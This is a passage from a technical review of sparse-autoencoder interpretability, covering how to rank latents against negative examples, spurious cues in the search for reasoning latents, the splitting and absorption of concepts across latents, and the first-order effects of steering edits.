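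The researcher then adds posts by cat owners to the negatives. "My" appears in 90% of these posts, while the dog latent is active on 5% of them, the same as for the news articles. If cat posts make up a share $m$ of the negative set, the "my" latent's firing rate there is

$$q = 0.05(1-m) + 0.90m.$$

The scores change as follows:

| Cat posts among the negatives | $q$ of the "my" latent | $F$ of the "my" latent | $F$ of the dog latent |
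|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 10% | 0.135 | 2.83 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.53 | 5.25 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 5.25 |

A few cat posts among the negatives break the tie, but a dog latent that misses some dog posts may need more of them to rank first. For example, a latent active on 70% of dog posts and 2% of the negatives has an $F$ of 2.01 and ranks below the "my" latent until cat posts make up about 17% of the negatives. To keep the ranking from depending on the mix of negatives, the researcher can compute $F$ separately against each kind of negative and rank latents by their lowest value, as Ferrando and colleagues did across entity types.

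Using cat posts as negatives doesn't lower the score of every latent for an accompanying word or topic. Dog owners write about leashes and walks far more than cat owners do, so a latent for leashes would still score high. Adding news stories about dogs as positives would help, because "my" and leashes are both rare in them.

### Cues that AI agents found and missed

In the benchmark that Tan and colleagues built, AI agents write their own test texts while searching for a latent. For the concept of cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate latent with an activation of 33 on sentences about the animal. The agent then tested phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The latent's activation was 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", so the agent rejected it.

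Another agent, GLM-5.2, wrote an equally useful negative example but misread the result. It was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, and its candidate had an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The agent dismissed this activation as negligible and submitted the latent, which Tan and colleagues think responds to the format of clinical documents.

Max pooling makes a search more sensitive to isolated words. In a search for a Portuguese-text latent, one agent's latent activated at 5.56 on a single Portuguese loanword in a negative text, compared with about 3 on a full Portuguese sentence. Its AUROC was 0.969 with the maximum and 1.000 with the mean of the three highest token activations. Averaging several tokens doesn't help when the cue recurs throughout the text, as a style of writing does.

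### The search for reasoning latents

Language models that reason in writing use stock phrases such as "Let", "Wait" and "First, I need to". Ma and colleagues tested whether the latents that best separate reasoning from other text respond to the reasoning or to these phrases. They require a genuine reasoning latent to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on reasoning across varied subjects and much less active on other text.
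- It is not active on non-reasoning text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording and tone but keeps the reasoning.

The main experiments used three layers each of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers tested each layer on two reasoning datasets, one of difficult maths problems and one of questions from varied fields, for a total of 14 configurations. Three more models add six, and two alternative rankings appear to account for the last two of the paper's 22. The negatives came from the Pile, and all texts were 64 tokens long.

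The researchers selected 100 latents by Cohen's $d$, which ranks latents in the same order as $F$ here. In the main configurations, these latents had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, or an $F$ of roughly 0.23 to 0.54. With 1,000 texts from each source, chance could produce an $F$ of only about 0.02. The latents still separated the sets far less well than latent A in the earlier tables, so the study tests moderately good separators.

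### Inserting a few words

For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted some of them into non-reasoning texts in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text. Three tokens are less than 5% of a 64-token text. The researchers compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, computed Cohen's $d$ for the change in activation, and classified each latent by the largest of its eight results. Combining the 1,400 candidates from the main configurations gives:

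| Effect of the insertion | Share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's main result, that insertion activated 45–90% of candidates, includes candidates with small effects. In an earlier version, the range was 59–94%. Taking the best of eight results inflates these percentages only slightly, because a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors with 500 texts in each group.

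Inserting a few words can significantly increase a latent's activation without fully reproducing its response to reasoning. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, insertion raised the candidate latents' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they had on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

Stock phrases alone explain much less of the separation in two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Inserting them had a large effect on only 15 of 378 candidates, and 43–56% showed any effect, depending on the configuration.

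The insertion test would wrongly count against a latent for dogs, because its most activating token is probably "dog" and a text with "dog" inserted does mention a dog. The test is informative for reasoning because a text can contain "therefore" without any reasoning.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Latents that the insertions did not activate might respond to reasoning or to a more complex pattern of style. Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine up to 20 of these latents in each configuration. Gemini read the texts that activated a latent and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the proposal and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they no longer fit it.

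A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after finding three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 117 examined in the three additional models. One latent responded to "First, I need to", including in a text about coring an apple. Another was active on a first-person solution to dividing 17 candies between two children, but inactive on a paraphrase that did the same division without "I".

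A latent that missed one paraphrase in ten would have at least three misses in ten rounds, or 50 paraphrases, 89% of the time. In two rounds, or ten paraphrases, it would have that many only 7% of the time. But of the 153 latents for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% failed within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. Most of the latents therefore made frequent errors on these texts. Gemini wrote the texts specifically to make them fail, however, so their error rates on ordinary text could be much lower.

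Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet several of the texts classified as non-reasoning describe someone planning a task, such as working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf. One paraphrase of a passage about the ethics of AI contains a conclusion but hardly any steps. The apple example is more convincing. Because a language model also made the final classification, people would need to check the texts before treating the count of zero as exact.

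### Other rankings of the same data

For one configuration, Ma and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with two other rankings, AUROC and the ratio of firing rates on reasoning and non-reasoning text. Insertion had at least a small effect on 95% of the latents selected by AUROC and 96% of those selected by the ratio, compared with 90% for Cohen's $d$. Gemini found counterexamples for the remaining five AUROC latents and four ratio latents.

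The paper describes the overlap among the three lists as substantial. The AUROC and ratio lists also have the same average $d$ and average AUROC to three decimal places, so they probably contain nearly the same latents. If so, the two extra rankings amount to little more than one additional test.

If every positive text contains a cue and no negative text does, changing the measure cannot distinguish a latent for the cue from a latent for the concept. Perfect latents for the two would be active on exactly the same texts, so any measure based only on which texts activate a latent must give them equal scores. A measure that also uses activation strength may rank one above the other, but a stronger or steadier latent isn't more likely to represent the concept. Only texts that contain the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue, can distinguish the two latents.

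### Why sparsity may favour stock phrases

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to represent a fixed cue better than varied behaviour. In their simplified model, the activation vector on a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The SAE has $k$ perpendicular decoder directions of length one, including $v_1$. The cue always adds $v_1$ with strength $a$. The reasoning adds a random vector $g$, which spreads evenly over the other $k-1$ directions and has an average squared length of one.

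With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activations, the best code moves every activation towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero. The cue's activation drops only from $a$ to $a-\lambda/2$. But reasoning has a typical size of just $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so most of it falls below the threshold. The expected share of its squared length that the SAE keeps is at most

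$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With 16,384 latents, $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the SAE keeps 97.5% of the cue's strength but at most 0.15% of the reasoning component's squared length.

A TopK SAE has a similar limit. It retains the cue in full if the cue's activation is among the $K$ largest. The expected share of the reasoning component that it keeps is at most

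$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1))+2\right),$$

which is about 7% for 16,384 latents with 50 active.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is much of what the experiments are meant to test. If reasoning varied along only 20 of the SAE's directions, an SAE with 50 active latents could represent all of it. Real decoder directions are also not perpendicular, and training can adapt them to patterns in the data.

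Ma and colleagues call the analysis "stylized" and limit their conclusions to single latents found by contrastive search. They don't rule out latents that mix stock phrases with some aspect of reasoning. The model might also spread its reasoning over many latents or represent it nonlinearly.

### Whether the definition is too strict

A latent that responds to planning phrases could fail these criteria and still be useful, because planning phrases and reasoning usually occur together. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) identified latents that respond to vocabulary associated with reasoning. Amplifying these latents improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. The researchers also report that the latents appear only in models with reasoning abilities.

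*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts with words, keeping latents that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely and then ranking them by how well they control the model. Steering with the selected latents could move a model from a mistaken line of reasoning to a correct one, which raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues reply that their definition is "intentionally strict". They cite earlier work that substantially improved a model's accuracy on competition maths by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with a word such as "wait". If improving accuracy were enough to make something a reasoning latent, a latent for the word "wait" could qualify.

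Their own small steering test produced no improvement. They amplified each of the three highest-ranked latents in one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on the AIME maths competition was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The two lowest GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so steering at this strength may have damaged the model's output in general. The researchers regard the test as supplementary and do not use it to decide what the latents represent.

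The strict definition is appropriate for claiming that a latent represents reasoning regardless of wording. Someone who only wants longer or better answers can accept a latent that responds to planning phrases. Monitoring falls between these cases, because a monitor may work on ordinary text but fail when a model reasons in an unfamiliar style. Precision and recall on paraphrased texts would show how often that happens, which a pass-or-fail count doesn't.

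### Latents with several meanings

A latent can also score highly even if it responds to something unrelated as well as to the concept. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of texts about dogs, 90% of texts about tax refunds and no others, and each subject appears in one text in 1,000. With 50 randomly chosen negatives, there is a 95% chance that none is about tax refunds. If none is, and the latent is active on 90% of the positives, its $F$ is 9.

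In a random collection of texts, only about half of those that activate the latent mention dogs. These false alarms are so rare that they hardly change $F$, as in the earlier example of a rare concept. The researcher would need about 3,000 random negatives for a 95% chance of including even one text about tax refunds. Reading texts that activate the latent would reveal the second meaning much faster.

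Some latents that seem to have two meanings respond to a single word with two senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked at latents that were active on an ambiguous word in more than 30% of texts for at least one of its senses. Depending on the layer and the SAE, 18–33% of them were active on both senses with little difference in strength (a Cohen's $d$ below 0.5). These shares were similar whether the SAE had 32,000 or 128,000 latents.

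*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses ambiguous words to create difficult negatives. A language model lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one sense, and writes texts that use the unrelated sense. For dogs, the texts might mention the bark of a tree, a boxer in the ring or a pointer in a computer program.

*AxBench* also shows how the way researchers produce texts can introduce a cue. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive responses and the model under study writes the ordinary negatives, so a latent for GPT-4o-mini's style could separate the two sets. The sets also differ in genre, because the positives match the concept's genre while the ordinary negatives mix general text, code and maths. The difficult negatives remove the difference in style because GPT-4o-mini writes them too. However, Wu and colleagues include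 them only in the evaluation data, so they would not help a researcher who ranks latents on the training data.

### Matched negatives

The closest matches are minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the property of interest. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses minimal pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of grammar. Both sentences have nearly the same words and topic, so wording and topic can explain little of any difference in activation.

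Pairs also allow a more sensitive score. The researcher subtracts the latent's activation on the negative text from its activation on the matching positive text, then divides the squared mean of these differences by their variance. If $c$ is the covariance between the two activations across pairs, the result is

$$F_{\text{pair}}=\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2-2c}.$$

Variation that both texts in a pair share, such as a change of topic from one pair to the next, increases $c$, so it no longer lowers the score. The "my" latent would have a mean difference of zero if both texts in every pair contained "my".

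If the negatives are made by replacing "dog" with "cat" in each sentence, the word "dog" still distinguishes the positives from the negatives. The positives should therefore also include "spaniel" and "puppy", and the negatives should include "hot dog". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses sentence pairs that keep the word and change its meaning, such as "space" for the region beyond Earth and for a gap between teeth.

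Matching controls only for the properties the researcher matches. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which matches latents instead of texts, compares two groups of latents that differ in accuracy by pairing latents with similar firing rates. The accuracy gap remained at 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, so firing rates alone could not explain it, but the paper notes that the groups might still differ in content. Close matching also reduces the amount of data. The strictest criterion kept only 55% of the possible pairs.

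### Paraphrases, new sources and general text

Paraphrasing the positive texts shows whether a latent depends on their wording. If a latent is active on 5% of the negatives, 90% of the original positives and only 40% of the paraphrased positives, paraphrasing lowers its $F$ from 5.25 to 0.43. The same person or model should also paraphrase the negatives, because otherwise the paraphraser's style becomes a new cue.

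Random labels provide another check when the labels apply to single words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives each distinct word a random part of speech and retrains the classifier. A classifier that relied only on word identity would fit the random labels as well as the real ones. The equivalent check in a search for one latent is to compare the top $F$ for nouns with the top $F$ for random groups of words.

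A second data source can expose cues that are specific to the first. In the six Gemma 3 layers for which Ma and colleagues report the overlap, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for the maths dataset were also in the top 100 for the general questions. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 latents would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the top latents were specific to one dataset. Some of that difference may reflect subject matter. A latent on both lists can still respond to a cue that both datasets share, and Gemini found only such cues when it examined shared latents that had resisted the insertions.

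For the last check, the researcher runs the SAE on a large sample of general text and reads a random selection of the texts that activate the latent, including those that activate it weakly. The share of these texts that contain the concept estimates the latent's precision on general text. With 100 texts, the standard error is at most five percentage points.

It also helps to calculate how much of the latent's total activation falls on a few tokens. Ma and colleagues used the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation. In the main configurations, these accounted for more than half of total activation in 30–78% of candidates. For a dog latent, a short list of "dog", "puppy" and breed names would be reassuring, while "my" and "leash" would point to cues that need their own negative examples.

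## Concepts divided among several latents

Even with well-matched negatives, a search for a dog latent can fail because the SAE has no single latent for dogs. It may have one latent for spaniels, another for huskies and a third for puppies, with none active on most dog texts. The scores described so far are computed for each latent separately, so they can rank all of these below a latent that is active on more dog texts but less specific to dogs.

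### Splitting

Splitting occurs when several narrower latents each represent part of one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to interpret, and together they can detect the letter in either form.

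A ranking by $F$ handles such latents badly. For a latent with a fixed strength and no false alarms, $F = p/(1-p)$. If $m$ latents divide a concept equally, $p = 1/m$ and each of them scores

$$F = \frac{1}{m-1}.$$

Five latents that are each active on a different fifth of the dog texts, and on no other texts, score 0.25 each. A latent for animals that is active on 70% of the dog texts and 30% of the negatives scores 0.38, so it ranks above all five. Yet the five together are a perfect detector, because their union is active on every dog text and on no negatives, which gives $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and an infinite $F$.

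The union scores so high because the five latents are never active together. In units of squared strength, each latent has a variance of 0.16 on the positive set and each pair has a covariance of $-0.04$, so the variance of their sum is $5 \times 0.16 - 20 \times 0.04 = 0$. If the latents were uncorrelated, their best weighted sum would score only 1.25, the total of their individual scores.

Latents that share a concept are also hard to distinguish from chance in a small dataset. With 50 texts per set, if four or more latents divide the concept equally, each scores below the chance maximum calculated earlier. With 500 texts per set, even a latent with one of 20 equal shares would score 0.053, which is above the chance maximum for that size.

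### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some instances of its concept because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that detects tokens starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", where a latent for variants of that word activates instead.

The "short" latent also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount in that direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with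 S" component out of its decoder direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Training for sparsity encourages this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The model's activation is $f_1+f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on other words that start with "s". Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$, in which $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption from 0 to 1:

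$$e_1=f_1-\delta f_2,\quad e_2=f_2,\quad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1.$$

On "short", the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. The sparsity penalty therefore favours full absorption. If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words that start with "s", the average sum drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

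In this proof, the second decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, but many SAEs fix its length at one. The second activation must then grow to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The sum on "short" becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

A general latent with such a gap can still score very well. Suppose it is active on 90% of dog texts and no others, and the 10% it misses are exactly the texts about huskies. Then $F = 9$, the same as if the misses were scattered at random. But on a forum where 90% of the dog posts are about huskies, the latent would have a recall of 10% and an $F$ of 0.11. To find the gap, a researcher can read the positives on which the latent is inactive, or compute $p$ separately for each kind of dog.

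Absorption can also be partial. In a toy experiment where the strength of the general concept varied, the general latent's activation was 1.00 when the concept appeared alone and 0.22 when it appeared at the same strength with the specific concept. If the latent's activation were 0.22 on 20% of the positives, 1.00 on the rest and 0 on all negatives, its firing-rate difference and AUROC would both be 1. The weak activations would reduce $F$ from infinity to 7.3, but a score of 7.3 would not look like a warning.

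### Measuring absorption

The first-letter task suits this research because the correct labels are known with certainty. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the model's activations at the final word and compared it with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs. No SAE had latents that matched the classifiers. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

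Low recall has several possible causes, so the researchers used a stricter test for absorption:

1. Select the main latents for a letter, allowing more than one if the SAE has split it.
2. Find tokens that the classifier identifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

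The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the classifier gets right. The similarity threshold is low enough that about one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. The test relies mainly on the requirement for a dominant effect. This requirement makes the test conservative, because cases in which several latents share the role or the main latent is weakly active are missed.

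The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer the model has copied the information about the letter to a later token.

*SAEBench* later replaced the removal step with a direct measure of how much each latent adds along the classifier's direction. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this gives more consistent results across layers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) interprets the *SAEBench* results as confirming that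 SAEs with few active latents have more absorption.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question whether absorption always involves a general latent and a narrower one. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they considered the latents active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and took the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the latents chosen this way closely matched their letter. A latent for "b", for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

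In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it was also active on "estanding". About half the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the letter. These latents therefore overlapped with the general one instead of representing a narrower part of it.

Most absorbing latents responded to a single word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for about 1% of the general latent's misses, and together they accounted for 50–71%. If a general latent misses 20% of the positives, a latent that fires on 1% of those misses and nothing else has an $F$ of 0.002. A researcher would not find it through any ranking of single latents, and adding two or three such latents would raise recall very little.

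### Why the top few latents make a poor set

When a concept has only a few parts, a researcher might hope to find them all by taking the ten latents with the highest $F$. But a latent's $F$ doesn't depend on which texts the other latents cover. Suppose there are 100 dog texts and three latents with no false alarms, all with the same fixed strength:

| Latent | Dog texts on which it is active | $F$ |
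|---|---|---|
| G | 1–60 | 1.50 |
| G′ | 1–58 | 1.38 |
| H | 61–100 | 0.67 |

The top two are G and its near-copy G′, which together cover only 60 texts. G and H would cover all 100.

Applying Fisher's criterion to a set of latents, with their covariances included, avoids this mistake. The best weighted sum of G and its near-copy G′ has a score of 1.50, the same as G alone. Adding H makes the score infinite. A researcher can build a set by repeatedly adding the latent that raises this score the most, which requires each candidate's covariances only with the latents already in the set.

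### A greedy search tested against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses a similar search with on-off activations. The search first picks the latent that best matches the examples that have the concept. It then removes the examples on which that latent is active from the target and picks the latent that best matches the rest. Activations on the removed examples now count as false alarms, so G′ would score zero after G. The set of chosen latents counts as active when any of them is active, and the search stops when adding another latent no longer improves the set's F1.

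The study applied this method to SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The human labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and wing colour, and 80 kinds of everyday object. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents. More latents give more chances for an accidental match, and even an untrained SAE with random weights scored higher when it had more latents. The researchers therefore ran the same search on the untrained SAE and subtracted its F1 from each trained SAE's F1.

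Sets of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent for all four types of SAE on both datasets, and scores levelled off beyond three. The advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP on the bird attributes, because single latents scored poorly there. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per bird attribute, half the attributes had sets of five or fewer. For CLIP, all the sets scored well below a classifier trained on the image model's own activations.

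Taking the latents with the highest individual F1 worked much worse than the greedy search. For one type of SAE trained on the everyday images, sets of ten chosen this way beat the untrained baseline by 0.08 with 256 latents and by 0.16 with 2,048, while the greedy search beat it by 0.34 and 0.40. Part of this gap comes from the stopping rule, because the greedy search could stop before ten latents, while the simpler method always used ten, including latents that added mostly false alarms.

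False alarms limit the score of any set of latents that counts as active whenever at least one member is active. Suppose five latents each cover a different fifth of the positives and are each independently active on 2% of the negatives. Their union covers all the positives but is active on 9.6% of the negatives. Its $F$ is 9.4, compared with 0.18 for each member, but would be infinite without the false alarms. This is another reason to use the precision-weighted selection that the study recommends.

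Latents that matched the labels better did not always represent the concept better. The researchers also edited images to change one attribute or remove one object, then checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of bird images, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Sets of latents, like single latents, can therefore pick up cues that accompany a concept.

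### How concentrated a concept is

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, measure how far a concept is concentrated in one latent. They train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the latents' activations. Its first question identifies the most informative latent, whose accuracy alone is $a_0$. They then remove that latent, retrain the tree and record the accuracy $a_1$ of the best remaining one. They also record the accuracies $c_1,\dots,c_n$ as the tree uses more latents. The score is

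$$\text{FMS}=a_0\times\frac{L+G}{2},\qquad L=2(a_0-a_1),\qquad G=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_0).$$

$L$ is high when no other latent can replace the best one, and $G$ is high when additional latents add little. In one example from a Llama 3 SAE, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowered the accuracy by only 0.05, so $L$ was 0.10. $G$ was 0.79, and the overall score was 0.34 out of 1.

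A low $L$ alone does not show whether latents are duplicates or complements. If two latents are identical and perfect, removing one has no effect, so $L=0$, $G=1$ and the score is 0.5. If five latents each perfectly detect a different fifth of a concept, each has an accuracy of 0.6 on balanced sets, and $L$ is again zero. Adding the other four one at a time raises the accuracy to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so $G$ is 0.75 and the score is about 0.23. Someone choosing latents should therefore look at $L$ and $G$ separately.

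The score also needs a baseline. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* averaged it over whole SAEs and found that the average barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on the bird images, but did distinguish them on the everyday images.

### When one latent is enough

Another way to combine latents is to require all of them to be active at once. This reduces false alarms, whereas requiring only one active latent reduces misses. Suppose three broad latents are each active on every dog text and, independently of one another, on 40% of other texts. Each has an $F$ of 1.5. All three are active together on only 6.4% of the other texts, so the combination has an $F$ of 14.6.

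Zhang and colleagues worked out when such combinations can separate a concept. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of the model's activations. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. For a finite set of texts, one latent can separate the concept if the convex hulls of the positives and negatives do not touch. Several latents that must all be active can separate the concept if no negative lies inside the positives' hull, since each latent can exclude different negatives.

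A group of latents can also be treated as detecting the concept when any one of them is active. The same reasoning then applies with positives and negatives swapped, so such a group can separate the concept if no positive lies inside the convex hull of the negatives. All these conditions concern only whether suitable latents could exist, and training may not produce them.

The researchers then tested combinations of up to 20 latents on ten image classes and Yelp reviews with each rating from one to five stars. They ranked the latents by F1 and required the top $N$ to be active together. For pictures of tench, a fish, five ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. In very sparse SAEs, adding latents usually lowered F1, because the latents covered different parts of the concept and were rarely active together.

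Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best score with several latents. But when the comparison included TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single TopK latent. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the values of the other latents, so the boundary of a single latent need not be flat. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends partly on the SAE. The study also ranked latents by their individual F1 and did not search for latents that complement each other, so it may have missed better combinations.

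### Choosing a method

Sparse probes are the most flexible way to choose a set. Chanin and colleagues trained a penalised classifier, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a second classifier on those alone. The same kind of penalised classifier had chosen the best sets of eight neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. Chanin and colleagues counted a concept as split if adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent clearly raised F1 for the letter "L" but made little difference for "N". *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold but counts latents as representing a letter only if their F1 is above 0.4.

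A jump in F1 doesn't prove that the concept is split, because a probe can also improve by subtracting an unrelated latent, like the comma latent in the earlier example. The greedy search for a union cannot subtract latents, so its sets are easier to interpret, though a probe may classify more accurately.

Grouping latents with similar decoder directions requires no labels and can remove near-copies from a ranking, but it is less reliable for finding the missing parts of a concept. In the idealised model of absorption, with decoder directions of length one, a fully absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent. In the real example, the "short" latent's similarity to the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12. A threshold low enough to include such latents could also include many unrelated ones.

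Another option is to train the SAE with one latent reserved for each labelled concept, as Härle and colleagues do. Each reserved latent is trained to match its concept's labels while the SAE learns to reconstruct the activations. They report much higher concentration scores than for ordinary SAEs. The researcher no longer has to search for those concepts' latents, but must choose the concepts before training, and a reserved latent can still learn a cue that accompanies the labels.

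Searching for sets of latents also increases the risk of a chance match. A dictionary of 65,536 latents contains about 2 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples. The greedy search examines only a small fraction of them, but it still picks each new latent for its fit to the remaining examples. The earlier checks with held-out texts and shuffled labels should therefore cover the whole search, including the choice of how many latents to keep.

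## Whether high-scoring latents change what the model does

A researcher who has found a latent for dogs may want to use it to steer the model towards writing about dogs, or ablate it (remove its contribution) to stop the model from doing so. A high separation score doesn't guarantee that either will work.

When the labels come from the texts themselves, the Fisher-style score $F$ depends only on the model's layers up to the SAE, while the effect of steering depends on the layers after it. Replacing all the later layers would leave every latent's $F$ unchanged but could change the effect of steering with it. A latent for dogs can separate texts perfectly and still have no influence on the output if the later layers don't use its direction or get the same information from another latent.

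### The first-order effect of an edit

Let $h$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $y(h)$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Let $\Delta$ be the edit, meaning the vector that steering or ablation adds to $h$. The gradient $g$ lists how fast $y$ changes with each number in $h$. For a small edit, the output changes by about $\Delta^\top g$. The average over prompts is the edit's first-order effect, which Guo and colleagues call its intervention attribution:

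$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^\top g\right].$$

Steering at one token with strength $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, so its first-order effect on a prompt is $\varepsilon\, d^\top g$. Ablation subtracts $z_\tau d$ at each token $\tau$, where $z_\tau$ is the latent's activation there, so its first-order effect is

$$-\sum_\tau z_\tau\, d^\top g_\tau.$$

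Suppose the dog latent has an activation of 8 on the word "dog" and zero elsewhere, and $d^\top g_\tau$ is 0.05 at that word. Ablating the latent should then lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.4, which multiplies its probability by 0.67.

A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $g$ for every token of a prompt at once. Estimating each latent's effect then takes only a few dot products with $g$. Measuring the steering effects of 65,536 latents directly would require running the rest of the model at least 65,536 times per prompt.

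The first-order approximation can fail when the edit is large enough for the gradient to change along the way. In a simple example from Guo and colleagues, a latent's activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is the squared activation divided by 4. Ablating the latent lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of $-0.5$. But the gradient at 2 is 1, so the first-order effect is $-2$ on those prompts and $-1$ on average, which is twice the true change. A straight line through the recorded outputs gives the correct answer here.

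### Why recorded data leave the effect open

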